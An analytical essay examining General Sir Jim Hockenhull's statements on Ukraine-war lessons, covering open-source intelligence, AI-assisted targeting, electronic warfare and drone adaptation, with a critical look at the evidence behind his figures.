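# General Sir Jim Hockenhull on the lessons of the Ukraine war for AI and data-driven warfare

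## Hockenhull's career and the record of his views

General Sir Jim Hockenhull is a retired British Army officer who ran Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He then led the command responsible for the armed forces' cyber, intelligence and digital work until 2026. His main conclusion from the war is that "whoever learns fastest is going to win", as he said in *How open-source intelligence has shaped the Russia-Ukraine war*, a talk whose text the government published in December 2022.

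A few months later he extended the argument to small forces such as Britain's. *Britain will learn lessons from Ukraine conflict* (UK Defence Journal, 2023) quotes a speech in which he called digitisation, or software, "a way of generating mass". Mass is the quantity of people, weapons and ammunition that a force can bring to a fight and replace as it loses them. Britain has little of it, and Hockenhull claimed that good data and software can partly make up for the shortage. He concluded that Britain must change how it organises its forces and buys for them, with the services sharing more data and dealings with industry becoming quicker and less contractual.

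Hockenhull spoke far more about data, learning and jamming than about particular drones. None of his published speeches compares one type of drone with another.

### Terms

Open-source intelligence comes from public or commercially available material, such as satellite images, social media and citizens' reports. Data fusion means combining reports from many sensors and sources into one picture that commanders can act on. Much of this work serves the targeting cycle, which runs from detecting a possible target to deciding, striking and assessing the result. In 2022 Hockenhull described a similar loop in which forces sense and understand, decide and orchestrate, act, and then learn and adapt. Each side tries to complete the loop faster than the other.

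AI-assisted targeting uses software to help people find, identify or rank targets, while a person decides whether to strike. Hockenhull discussed AI in roughly this sense in Forces News' *UK must 'exploit' AI opportunities whilst remaining morally sound*, where he credited it with helping analysts identify targets faster and more accurately. He also said that when a decision could kill someone, the people making it must understand what the AI is doing.

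Electronic warfare is the use of radio and other electromagnetic signals to detect, jam or deceive an enemy, and the protection of one's own signals. Jamming can cut the radio links and satellite navigation that many uncrewed systems need. These systems are drones and other vehicles with no one aboard, whether steered remotely or partly autonomous. Equipment or forces are software-defined if their abilities depend mainly on software, so engineers can change those abilities with an update instead of a new machine.

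Hockenhull's later remarks also refer to British policy. The 2025 Strategic Defence Review, which set the direction of UK defence policy, called for a Digital Targeting Web, a programme to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed services. ASDNews' *UK to Deliver Pioneering Battlefield System* (2025) reported the government's example, in which a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a threat and an F-35 aircraft, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. The government's delayed Defence Investment Plan, published in 2026, funds the review's commitments.

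### Posts and responsibilities

Hockenhull joined the Army's Intelligence Corps in 1986. According to his official biography, *General Sir Jim Hockenhull KBE ADC Gen*, he spent ten years on operational tours and most of his career in joint posts, which serve all the armed services. He was Chief of Defence Intelligence from December 2018 to May 2022.

That post put him in charge of an organisation with many kinds of secret source. Lieutenant General Matthew Jones, who has led it since July 2026, said in *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar* (2026) that it has nearly 4,000 staff, including linguists, imagery analysts, data scientists and handlers of human agents, and that teams at its centre at Wyton monitor threats around the clock. The staff figure is from 2026, but the range of work gives a fair idea of what Hockenhull could draw on when he judged Russia's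 intentions.

In May 2022 he took over Strategic Command, the joint command that ran the capabilities the services share. He listed these in *Gen Jim Hockenhull DSEI 2023 Keynote* (2023): intelligence, cyber and special forces, the headquarters that runs British operations around the world, medical services, overseas bases, military education and Defence Digital, which provides the ministry's networks. He also covered two newer bodies, the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre and the Integration Design Authority, a team inside Strategic Command that sets common standards so that the services' systems can exchange information. Hockenhull also oversaw the National Cyber Force, Britain's offensive cyber organisation, jointly with the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

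Hockenhull was responsible for networks, intelligence and the connections between the services. Other chiefs ran the Army, the Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force, and had most of Britain's tanks, guns, warships and combat aircraft. This helps to explain why he talked about data more than about weapons. In Forces News' *Sir Jim Hockenhull*, he said that he did not really command at all, and that his job was to support and enable other people.

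In September 2025 Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (CSOC) replaced Strategic Command, with Hockenhull as its first commander. He described his new duties in *General Sir Jim Hockenhull's DSEI 2025 Keynote Speech* (2025). CSOC became the lead command for targeting, and he answered to ministers for delivering the Digital Targeting Web. He had four other priorities from the Strategic Defence Review:

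- a Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, due by November 2025, with a Digital Warfighting Group to follow by July 2026
- closer coordination of intelligence work across defence, through the new Military Intelligence Services
- a Defence Counter-Intelligence Unit, also due by November 2025
- stronger military medical services

Hockenhull left the military in June 2026, according to the *Guest speaker biography* (2026) that the accountancy institute ICAEW issued for its annual dinner. Forces News had reported in *Lt Gen Sir Rob Magowan* that Magowan, a Royal Marine, would succeed him.

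### The disclosure of February 2022

On 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion, Defence Intelligence posted a map on Twitter that showed the routes Russian forces would take into Ukraine. Governments rarely publish secret intelligence about an attack that has not yet happened. Hockenhull explained the decision at a London conference the following year, as reported in The Record's *UK National Cyber Force operations to become 'more embedded' with policing* (2023). About ten days before the war, Russia falsely claimed that its troops were withdrawing from the border, which persuaded him to start releasing his organisation's reports. Some people ridiculed the map and compared it to the arrows in *Dad's Army*, a British television comedy, but a week later broadcasters were showing similar maps.

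He reasoned that a lie is very hard to correct once it has spread, so the truth has to come out first. He called this "pre-bunking" in Forces News' *Top UK general says decision to publish Putin's Ukraine invasion plan*. By 2026 he was saying, in The Record's *Britain's next war won't be an away game*, that he had also wanted to prepare the British public for a war in Europe and to show Moscow how much London knew. The post ended with the statement that President Putin could still choose peace, which Hockenhull thought extremely unlikely.

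Almost nobody in government liked the idea when Hockenhull proposed it, except Ben Wallace, the Defence Secretary, whose backing was enough. When Hockenhull moved to Strategic Command, Wallace publicly praised the disclosures in a statement reproduced in techUK's *Lieutenant General Sir James Hockenhull appointed new Commander United Kingdom Strategic Command* (2022). Hockenhull realised that a single post would achieve little, so he set up a team to turn classified reports into versions fit for the public. The team had to leave out anything that might expose a source or method, so readers of the map got the conclusion without the evidence behind it. The invasion soon proved the conclusion right, though publishing it did not deter the attack.

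### The public record

Six statements contain most of what Hockenhull has said about the war's lessons:

- 7 November 2022: a members' webinar at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence institute, which RUSI recorded as *How Open-Source Intelligence Has Shaped the Russia-Ukraine War* (2022). The government published the text on 9 December.
- 23 March 2023: a keynote at the Strategic Command conference, on learning, digitisation and partnerships.
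- 12 September 2023: a keynote at DSEI, a large arms fair in London, on people, partnerships and productivity. The date comes from the programme that Strategic Command (2023) issued.
- 15 February 2024: a speech at RUSI on cyber and electronic warfare, which the government published on 23 February as *Leading the cyber and electromagnetic domain*. RUSI gives the earlier date.
- 9 September 2025: the date on which the government published his second DSEI keynote, on CSOC and the Digital Targeting Web.
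- Summer 2026: an interview with Recorded Future News, which publishes The Record, on the 2022 disclosure, cyber operations and the targeting web.

The 2026 interview took place after Hockenhull left the armed forces in June and a few days before Britain appointed its fifth prime minister since the invasion.

The Forces News interview on AI very probably dates from late January 2024. Forces News published several articles based on its conversation with Hockenhull. One describes the invasion as almost two years ago, and another has a photograph of him with the date 25 January 2024 in its caption.

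The government published both DSEI speeches and both RUSI talks at length, but UK Defence Journal printed an excerpt of the March 2023 speech, and The Record edited its 2026 interview for length and clarity.

Two further appearances add nothing usable to the record. Hockenhull spoke at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 18 April 2024, and the Atlantic Council's *General Jim Hockenhull on an innovative UK Strategic Command* (2024) is a 59-minute video without a transcript. The conference company Defence IQ billed him for a keynote on 30 April 2025 at a meeting on command systems and surveillance. Its *C4ISR Post Show Report 2025* (2025) advertises summaries of the keynotes but does not quote him. The organisers' advance notices for both events list topics such as AI and work with allies, but they are not evidence of what he said about them.

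### How much weight his remarks can bear

The best reason to take Hockenhull seriously is that he saw secret reporting unavailable to outside analysts. While he was in post, Britain was passing a good deal of intelligence to Ukraine. He also published a forecast of the invasion that was unusually easy to test, and Russia invaded within a week.

Other forecasts are harder to judge. In the BBC's *Predicting Russia's next step in Ukraine* (2022), an interview from that summer, he said that decisive military action by either side was unlikely before the end of the year. Ukraine then retook much of the Kharkiv region in September and the city of Kherson in November. Whether his forecast was wrong depends on whether those gains count as decisive.

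His knowledge was also uneven. He told The Record in 2026 that British intelligence had understood Russia's plan well, including its expectation that Kyiv would fall in five to seven days. It had understood less about how Ukraine meant to fight, because the Ukrainians were reluctant to share their plans with anyone. About a week before the invasion, his staff wrote an assessment of Russia's weaknesses, including poor logistics, badly trained conscripts and dependence on a quick success. They did not imagine that all of these would affect the invasion at the same time. The lesson he stressed most concerns Ukrainian adaptation, although his organisation initially understood Ukraine less well than Russia.

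For nearly all of this period he spoke as an official with programmes to run. In his DSEI speeches he asked companies that sell to the ministry for help with recruitment, common technical standards and access to data. At RUSI in 2024 he said that cyber and electronic warfare needed the right investment. An officer whose command handles data has an obvious interest in the idea that data wins wars. But at DSEI in 2023 he rejected the view that the forces were hollow or underfunded, pointed to an annual budget of more than £50 billion, and argued for spending it better. After retiring he no longer spoke for the ministry, but he still had a stake in the outcome. In 2026 he described himself and his team as early advocates of investment in targeting, and welcomed the money in the Defence Investment Plan.

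Hockenhull's views predate the war. In September 2020 he told journalists that adversaries were using advanced technology in ways that would make it hard for the West to keep pace, as the government reported in *Chief of Defence Intelligence comments on threats the UK will face*. In a 2021 speech, described in DSEI's *Defining the International Response to an Age of Acceleration*, he said he wanted Britain to outpace its rivals and seize the benefits of new technology. He therefore already believed in speed and technology when the war began. The war may have proved him right, or he may have noticed mainly the evidence that fit his views.

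Hockenhull named this danger several times. In 2022 he warned of confirmation bias in the lessons people were taking from Ukraine. At the 2023 London conference he complained of "an industry in lessons", and at RUSI in 2024 he said that anyone who screwed up their eyes tightly enough could find whatever lesson they wanted. He meant people who use the war to argue for more of one capability or less of another. The warning applies equally to his own arguments for better data and more electronic warfare.

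He rarely published evidence that would let others check his claims. His figure for drones lost to jamming came from published RUSI research, which makes it easier to trace but means that research can't independently support it. On most other points he offered a general judgement without published evidence. He accepted in 2026 that this is a weakness in how the state talks about defence, because if the evidence stays classified, officials are in effect asking the public for money on trust.

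His remarks are strong evidence of what he believed and what his command wanted to build, but much weaker evidence of why one side gained or lost ground. The claim that the fastest learner wins can also become circular, because it is easy to decide after a battle that the winner must have learned faster. A fair test needs a measure of adaptation that does not depend on the result, such as how many weeks a side takes to get round a new form of jamming.

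## Evidence from intelligence work: data fusion and AI-assisted targeting

Hockenhull made his fullest case for data in his RUSI talk on open-source intelligence, which the government published in December 2022. He began by playing down the novelty of such intelligence, saying that governments had collected foreign broadcasts and publications since the 1940s, but that the volume, the pace and the number of people who could join in had changed. He then said that Ukraine could in some ways count as "the first digital war" because much of Ukraine's digital capability came from commercial services rather than traditional military equipment.

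### The four stages and the citizen sensor

Hockenhull said a force must get through his four stages, from sensing and understanding to learning and adapting, fast enough to outpace its enemy. He gave no timings for them.

Most of his examples were about the first stage. From spring 2021, analysts combined commercial satellite images, technical data and social media posts to follow Russia's build-up. When Russia said in February 2022 that its troops were leaving the border, open-source researchers showed that the troops were moving into better positions to attack.

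Commercial satellites were less useful to Ukraine's own forces at that point. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, found that Ukraine at first had no organised way to combine national, allied and commercial images, and used them only occasionally. By 2025 the gap between satellite passes had shrunk from hours to minutes. Earlier, in August 2022, a Ukrainian charity contracted the company ICEYE to give the armed forces access to one of its radar satellites.

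According to Hockenhull, the larger change was that practically every citizen and phone became a sensor. Ukrainians reported Russian units through chatbots with a standard set of questions, so analysts could compare the answers.

In an invented example, a man near a village sees four armoured vehicles turn into a wood at ten past three. He enters what he saw, where and when into the chatbot and adds a photograph. The report travels over the ordinary mobile network. An analyst finds two other reports from the same hour, one of which gives six vehicles. A satellite image from that morning shows an empty wood, so the vehicles have probably just arrived. The analyst does not know whose they are and asks a drone team to look. The drone's video shows five vehicles with Russian markings. The wood is now a possible target, but an officer must check for civilians and friendly troops, choose a weapon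 and decide whether to strike. After a strike, more video helps to assess the damage.

The method works because several witnesses can correct one another. In the example, nobody on the ground counted the vehicles correctly, but their combined reports still sent the drone to the right place. However, each witness must have actually seen the vehicles. If all three repeated the same social media post, the analyst has only one report and a false sense of confirmation. An enemy can also send in false sightings.

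Hockenhull accepted that using civilians in this way raises ethical and moral problems, though he did not specify them. An obvious one is that Russian troops may treat anyone who reports their position as a fighter or a spy. He thought the Ukrainian public's commitment in a war of national survival made the practice easier to understand.

He also praised commercial networks as very hard to disrupt, because their owners need to keep customers connected. The evidence for this is mixed. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Russia attacked the KA-SAT satellite network at the start of the invasion and badly degraded Ukraine's ground networks. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, restored the connections. Ukraine received about 5,000 terminals by April 2022 and had as many as 200,000 by October 2025. Starlink has survived large-scale Russian jamming, but Ukraine now depends heavily on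 one company, which controls where the service works and on what terms.

### What open sources cannot answer

Hockenhull acknowledged the method's weaknesses. The amount of data was beyond comprehension. He said that 127 new devices joined the internet every second, which is about 11 million a day. More information brought more opinions but not much more truth. The open-source community sometimes followed a line of inquiry that led nowhere, and people had relied on social media posts when questioning him about events.

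Hockenhull compared his early career to doing a jigsaw with too few pieces and no picture on the box. Open sources now supplied almost endless pieces, but analysts could make almost endless pictures from them, so they needed secret sources to help choose among them.

Open sources in Ukraine were mostly strong on what was happening, where and when, but much weaker on why and what would come next. For instance, a photograph can show that a brigade has moved 40 kilometres, but not whether its commander plans to attack or only wants the enemy to expect an attack.

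Other British officers wanted to use more of this material despite its risks. Shephard Media's *Push for greater use of open source data, says senior British officer* reports that Lieutenant General Charlie Stickland, the chief of joint operations, saw substantial value in "unassured" data, which nobody has fully verified. Some things had to be assured, he said, "but how much is enough?" The answer surely depends on the use, because an unverified report is good enough to redirect a drone, but a strike needs much more assurance.

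Hockenhull estimated that open sources contributed perhaps 20% of "our current processes" and said that defence had to invert the proportion, which taken literally means raising it to 80%. He did not say what he was counting, which could be reports, staff hours or final judgements. The 20% is therefore best read as a senior officer's impression, and nobody could check whether the ministry had reached the target.

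The change Hockenhull wanted is clearer than the 80% figure. Analysts were building their picture from secret intelligence and adding open sources for "colour and flavour". He wanted them to start with open sources for the situation and its context, then combine that with secret reporting. Even if open sources made up 80% of the picture, secret sources would still provide much of the insight into motives and future plans.

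To get there, Hockenhull asked for freer spending, more outside partners and a different attitude to risk. He said defence should worry more about the consequences of moving slowly than about always complying with "legislative policy". The phrase is loose, and he may have meant slow internal rules rather than the law itself, but the difference matters when the information could lead to a strike.

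### The threat formula

Defence analysts often describe threat as capability plus intent. Hockenhull thought this left out the circumstances, and proposed two versions:

- in a largely benign context, threat = (capability + intent) ÷ context
- in a contested context, threat = (capability + intent) × context

Suppose a neighbouring country scores 6 for capability and 2 for intent, a total of 8, and context scores 2. The threat is 8 ÷ 2 = 4 in a benign setting and 8 × 2 = 16 in a contested one, four times as large even though the country's capability and intent are the same.

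These numbers are invented, but the example shows why the formula cannot measure anything. The whole difference between 4 and 16 comes from the analyst's decision to call the setting benign or contested, a judgement made before the arithmetic starts. The scores have no units, so an analyst who marked capability out of 100 and intent out of 10 would get different results. Adding the first two terms also means that a friendly country with a capability of 9 and no hostile intent would score 9 before any adjustment for context, more than the neighbour's 8.

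Hockenhull did not offer any scores. The formula is more useful as a reminder to consider what else is happening around a force before deciding how dangerous it is. A tank exercise near a border is more worrying after months of threats than in a quiet year. He thought open sources could supply that kind of context faster and in more depth than before.

### The invasion as a test

These ideas can be checked against the events Hockenhull described in a 2026 interview with The Record. British intelligence understood Russia's plan, including its timetable for finishing most of the operation in about 35 days. Britain therefore knew what Russia planned to do, where and when, and had also read its intent correctly.

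Ukraine's secrecy about its own plans made it hard to compare the two sides. Hockenhull said Russia ought to have had overwhelming force, although its timetable was "always ridiculous".

This partly supports what he had said in 2022. He was right that predicting what would happen next was the hard part, but he had also said secret sources were the remedy, and they worked much better on Russia than on Ukraine. The threat formula would not have helped either, because it describes only the attacker, and forecasting a war also requires estimating the defender's strength and will to fight.

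Hockenhull defended the forecasts by arguing that some failed partly because the intelligence had helped to prevent the predicted events. Intelligence changes the situation it describes because the people who receive it act on it, and Britain was passing a great deal to Ukraine. This defence is plausible, but it could excuse almost any wrong forecast. To test it, historians would need to know which warnings Ukraine received and what it did differently as a result. Jones, the present Chief of Defence Intelligence, made a more modest claim in November 2026, saying that his organisation cannot predict the future but can offer foresight that reduces uncertainty.

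### AI and the search for targets

The main argument for using AI in this work is the large volume of data. Hockenhull credited AI with bringing "pace and accuracy" to the search for targets, and he told Forces News that it moved analysts' work "up the value chain". Presumably he meant that software does more of the searching and people do more of the interpretation. He also warned that adversaries would use AI against British capabilities.

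He gave no figures for pace or accuracy, and accuracy is ambiguous here. Suppose software examines 10,000 objects in drone video, of which 100 are military vehicles. It finds 95 of the 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 objects, which is 99 false alarms. The analyst receives 194 alerts, and slightly more than half are wrong. Such software could still save a lot of time, provided someone checks the alerts before anyone fires.

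Ukraine's DELTA system is the best-known example of data fusion in the war. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, Ukraine's forces lacked their own data fusion software in February 2022 and accepted help from private technology companies. Those companies also tried to influence what intelligence Ukraine looked for, and Ukraine has since sought to develop its own platform.

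DELTA grew out of a volunteer drone group called Aerorozvidka and began in 2017 as a digital map. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* contrasts this bottom-up start with the Pentagon's long struggle to connect its forces through a centrally managed plan. Kostiuk and colleagues trace DELTA's later development. In 2022 it put reports from drones, artillery observers and intelligence units on a shared map, but brigades adopted it unevenly and soldiers often had to move screenshots between apps. The defence ministry authorised the system in 2023 and extended it to all of Ukraine's forces in August 2025. It now has modules for watching drone video, assigning drone missions and following a target from detection to strike.

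POST, the office that briefs the British Parliament on science and technology, cites a Ukrainian government statement that DELTA supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, AI trained on battlefield images analyses more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and helps identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time.

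The figure of "up to 2,000" is a maximum, not an average, and it comes from a government at war. DELTA may support a strike by planning it or only by displaying a map, and the total does not show how many strikes would have happened without it. Most importantly, a count of successes contains no error rate. If units made 2,500 strikes to get 2,000 successes, the other 500 might have hit empty fields, decoys, friendly troops or civilian cars, and the published number would be the same. Even a strike that destroys its target may kill civilians nearby. The 70% figure also leaves out how often the software identified something that was not a target.

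In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, published in November 2026, Noah Sylvia argued that AI has contributed less to Ukraine's successes than connecting its systems and data has. AI models need large amounts of good data, which Ukraine's decentralised forces often struggle to supply. Most AI therefore does narrow jobs such as recognising objects in video. This is compatible with the ministry's 70% figure, because object recognition is one of these narrow jobs. Sylvia's argument also supports the priorities of Hockenhull, who talked more about data than about AI.

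### AI guidance in drones

AI also helps some drones reach a target that a person has already chosen. Kostiuk and colleagues describe small add-on computers with cameras. A pilot flies the drone towards the target and locks on to it, and the computer steers for the last few hundred metres, where jamming or hills often cut the radio link. Simple versions follow a patch of contrast in the image and need no training. More advanced ones use machine learning to tell types of object apart, which helps the drone stay on target when smoke or trees obscure the view.

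Brave1, a defence technology body backed by the Ukrainian government, predicted that AI would raise the hit rate of small attack drones from 30–50% to 80% (Euromaidan Press, 2024). Brave1 promotes the technology, and the 80% figure is a forecast rather than a measured result.

Fuller autonomy has been slower to arrive. Units that use the coordination software of the Ukrainian company Swarmer typically fire up three to eight drones together, far fewer than the hundreds that military theorists imagine. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turrets can in theory fire at drones by themselves, but technicians and users told Sylvia that this function was immature and largely ineffective, so operators nearly always control the guns remotely. But Hauschild (2026) wrote in *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* that ten fully autonomous drones from a Ukrainian company had attacked Russian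 soldiers in a 2024 battlefield test.

### British access to Ukrainian training data

Britain can now learn from some of this material directly. An agreement signed with Ukraine on 24 August 2026 makes it the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, Ukraine's platform for training military AI (Prime Minister's Office, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, 2026). Thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors supply the platform with images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Three British start-ups have joined pilot projects, one of which uses buried fibre-optic cables as sensors to guard military bases.

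A month later, Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, set out the terms and reported that the platform holds more than 5 million labelled frames, mostly from DELTA. Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the release to protect its troops. British companies must work inside a secure system and cannot download the data. The ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially for equipment that works without communications or satellite navigation.

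The data should ease the shortage of realistic examples that holds back military AI, but it will not show how well the resulting software performs outside Ukraine. A model trained on Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may do worse in a Norwegian winter or a crowded port, and British testers would need separate images to find out.

### Human control and trust in allies

Hockenhull wanted commanders to understand any AI in their chain of decisions because, as he told Forces News, people whose decisions could kill need "surety" that they are making them accurately and properly. POST describes British policy in similar terms, as "meaningful human control" with human responsibility and accountability, and notes that Britain does not currently use lethal weapons that act without human involvement. No international law explicitly mentions AI in war, but the existing rules that protect civilians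 still apply.

In 2026 Hockenhull raised the harder question of whether a commander would rely on another country's information, trusting that its process was sound, when acting on it could kill someone. For example, a Royal Navy system might detect a threat that a Dutch aircraft then strikes. With a missile on its way, he said, there "may be no time for a second check". Britain already relies on some close partners in this way and would have to do so on a much larger scale.

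He was talking about allied data and did not mention AI at this point. The two positions are still compatible if the checking happens earlier. Allies could test each other's sensors and software in peacetime, share their error rates and agree which reports are good enough for which actions. A commander would then already understand the system in an emergency and would not need to stop to examine it.

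The case for skipping a second check is strongest in missile defence, where waiting may cost lives and a mistaken interception usually wastes a missile, although it could also bring down an airliner. The case is much weaker for a suspected command post in a town, because a commander can often wait for a drone to take another look.

The positions conflict if the ally's report comes from an AI model that the ally will not let Britain inspect. The British commander would then have to trust a process that nobody on the British side understands, which Hockenhull had earlier said should not happen. In 2026 he called this a hard question of trust and law and did not propose a rule for it.

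### Objections to faster targeting

Supporters of AI-assisted targeting begin by pointing to a shortage of capacity. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, argues that the alliance cannot strike hundreds of targets a day. It claims that AI, cloud computing and more authority for front-line troops could raise capacity more than tenfold without additional targeting staff.

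The most practical objection to that promise is that people would have less time to consider each target. If ten people work eight hours a day on 100 targets, each target gets 48 minutes of human attention. With 1,000 targets and the same staff, each gets less than five. A supporter can reply that most of the 48 minutes goes on finding files and copying coordinates, and that software can do this work and leave the judgement to people. That may be right, but it depends on how staff spend their time, which exercises could measure.

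Some critics doubt that human control is enough. Balis and O'Neill, in a RUSI paper on trust in AI, wrote that insisting on it is no longer adequate because AI is spreading through so many kinds of command work. Software that sorts and ranks reports affects a decision well before an officer is asked to approve a strike. The officer can refuse, but may see only the reports that the software ranked highest. Hockenhull's demand that commanders understand the AI partly addresses this problem, since it covers the whole chain of decisions and not only the last one.

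*AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), an Alan Turing Institute study based partly on interviews with defence practitioners and legal experts, lists legal accountability among the main problems of using AI in British battlefield command. Kostiuk and colleagues argue that, without a legal framework for machine responsibility, a human operator must remain accountable for lethal force. This is hard on an operator who had five minutes and no way to check the software's advice.

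AI could also accelerate crises and make it easier for states to start fighting, according to a 2025 UN report cited by POST. The Ministry of Defence, by contrast, expects that faster reactions will deter attackers. Both could be true in different crises, and the war in Ukraine is poor evidence for either because it began before these systems spread.

The usual reply to these objections is that the enemy will not wait. In June 2026 the head of the British armed forces said in *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week* that the side that adopts technology faster will win. Danylo Tsvok, who leads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that faster decisions were a matter of survival, although full integration of AI might be several years away. The argument is strong for Ukraine, where delay means more deaths every day. Britain is not under that pressure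 and has time to find out how often its software is wrong before relying on it in combat.

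## Evidence from the battlefield: drones, jamming, mass and adaptation

In a March 2023 speech that UK Defence Journal excerpted, Hockenhull said his first lesson from Ukraine was that "learning and adaption wins". He called the Ukrainians' ability to learn "incredible", gave Western armed forces and companies some of the credit, and contrasted it with Russia's failure to adapt. He said learning might even help a force that did not have enough mass. His second lesson was digitisation, which he thought could add mass by making Britain's "relatively limited capabilities" smart.

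### How software can add mass

Hockenhull did not explain the mechanism, but an invented example shows how it could work. A brigade launches 100 attack drones a week, and 20 hit their targets. Engineers then send out a software update that keeps the drones on course when jamming cuts the radio link, and the number of hits rises to 40 a week. Without the update, the brigade would have needed 200 drones a week to get that many hits, along with the pilots to fly them.

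Eventually the enemy changes its jammers and the rate falls back to 20%. The update produces 120 extra hits if that takes six weeks, but only 40 if it takes two. Software therefore adds mass only until the enemy adapts, so Hockenhull's lesson about digitisation depends on his lesson about learning.

The same calculation also favours large forces. An army with 1,000 drones would gain 200 hits a week from the update, ten times as many as the brigade. A small force can make up for its size with software only while its software is better than the enemy's. The number of drones launched also matters a great deal when few get through. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* takes its figure from a RUSI study of Ukraine's long-range attacks.

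Software cannot hold ground either. Kathleen Hicks, then the US Deputy Defense Secretary, said in London in December 2024 that "taking and holding territory still requires a capable ground force", according to the trade publication Army Technology. Sweijs, Feldhusen and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Lessons That Transfer*, a study for the Royal Netherlands Army, that drones supplement infantry but do not replace it.

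Ammunition is another limit. In *Meatgrinder*, a RUSI report on Russian tactics, Watling and Reynolds (2023) estimated that Russia fired about 12 million artillery rounds in 2022 and was on course to fire 7 million in 2023. Ukrainian officials put Russian production at 2.5 million a year. Better targeting can reduce the number of shells needed for each target, but it cannot help a battery that has no shells left.

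Air defence has a similar problem. Sweijs and colleagues report that Russia launched 728 drones and 13 missiles on a single day in July 2025. They put the price of a Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor at $4 million or more, so firing one at each drone would cost about $2.9 billion. They recommend using guns and cheap interceptor drones against most of the drones, and an army has to buy those in large numbers too.

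### Russia also adapted

Hockenhull's contrast between the two armies fits 2022 better than 2023. Two months after his speech, Watling and Reynolds reported that Russian forces had changed a good deal. After Ukrainian guided rockets destroyed Russian headquarters and ammunition stores in July 2022, Russia moved its main headquarters more than 120 km from the front and connected them through Ukraine's civilian telephone network. Its artillery could fire within three to five minutes of a drone finding a target. Tank crews fitted materials that hid their vehicles' heat, and fought at dusk and dawn, when thermal sights work less well.

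Much of this was a reaction to earlier disasters, and Watling and Reynolds thought that Russian forces still struggled to anticipate new threats. The Carnegie Endowment similarly concluded that Russia had shown in 2023 that it could learn, and had greatly expanded its use of drones and electronic warfare, but could not turn its equipment advantage into significant battlefield gains.

Ukraine's learning was uneven as well. Sweijs and colleagues report that casualty rates within a single Ukrainian corps ranged from 5–10% in some formations to 50% in others. They blame Soviet-era command habits and a recruitment system in which brigades compete for people. Ukrainian units also earn points for verified strikes and exchange those points for better equipment. This encourages good units to innovate, but weaker ones fall further behind. Hockenhull's praise for Ukrainian adaptation applies to the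 best brigades.

Drones controlled through fibre-optic cable are an awkward case for the idea that the fastest learner wins, because Ukraine had the idea early but Russia was better at mass production. A thin cable unwinds behind the drone and carries its commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukraine began experimenting with these drones in 2022 but struggled to make them in quantity. Russia saw the technology and rapidly increased production from November 2024.

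### The electronic warfare figures

By February 2024 Hockenhull was describing Russia as a much more capable opponent. He told his RUSI audience that Ukraine had become "the centre of electronic warfare across the globe". He had once studied the Russian sensors and electronic defences around Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and said they were nothing compared with what Russia now had at the front.

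Hockenhull said that about 10,000 drones a month were failing, and potentially being destroyed, because of the dense electronic environment, and that Russia had roughly one significant piece of electronic warfare equipment for every 10 km of front. Without effective protection, he said, uncrewed systems "become worthless". Jamming was also making missiles, rockets and guided munitions less accurate. Britain had moved away from electronic warfare during its 20 years of campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan, where it used only "niche elements".

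Hockenhull attributed the 10,000 figure to RUSI research from the previous summer. Both figures appear in Watling and Reynolds's report of 19 May 2023, but there the 10,000 is an estimate of Ukrainian drone losses from every cause. They wrote that Russian interference with navigation was "contributing to" the losses and did not say how many it caused. Gunfire, bad weather and pilots' mistakes could account for many of the others. The estimate comes from three interviews, with an officer of the Ukrainian General Staff, a Ukrainian drone specialist and a senior officer who assessed the war for Ukraine's partners.

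The 10 km figure comes from one interview, with the deputy commander of Ukraine's cyber and electromagnetic command. The front was about 1,200 km long, so the figure implies around 120 major systems. It excludes small jammers, and Ukrainian forces believed that every platoon of Russian line infantry had at least one device for jamming or hijacking drones. Hockenhull's first figure therefore probably exaggerated the damage from jamming, and his second understated how much jamming equipment Russia had.

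Neither figure gives a failure rate, because the number of flights is missing. If Ukraine lost 10,000 drones in 12,000 flights, the loss rate was about 83%, but over 200,000 flights it would be 5%, which commanders could probably accept.

### Drones and jamming since 2023

The RUSI figures were already nine months old when Hockenhull used them, and the contest has since changed several times. Kostiuk and colleagues trace its main stages:

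- Spring 2022: Ukrainian units used small commercial drones to spot Russian columns 8–10 km away.
- Later in 2022: Russia sent large jammers to the front on trucks. Ukrainian units responded with signal amplifiers and remote antennas.
- 2023: both sides relied more on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target through a camera. Jammers shrank from several tonnes to as little as 1 kg.
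- 2024: fibre-optic drones appeared in numbers.
- 2025: more drones used machine learning to find and follow targets.

Ukrainian companies made more than 2 million FPV drones in 2024, or about 170,000 a month. Sweijs and colleagues cite an estimate that Ukraine now uses 10,000 drones a day, as many as it was losing in a month in early 2023. Loss counts are now harder to interpret, because an FPV drone usually destroys itself when it hits, so the total includes successes as well as failures.

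Russian fibre-optic drones typically fly 10–25 km, and some reports give ranges of up to 65 km. They emit no radio signal for an enemy to detect, but they are heavier, slower and harder to control than radio drones. AI guidance for the last part of the flight is another way to overcome jamming.

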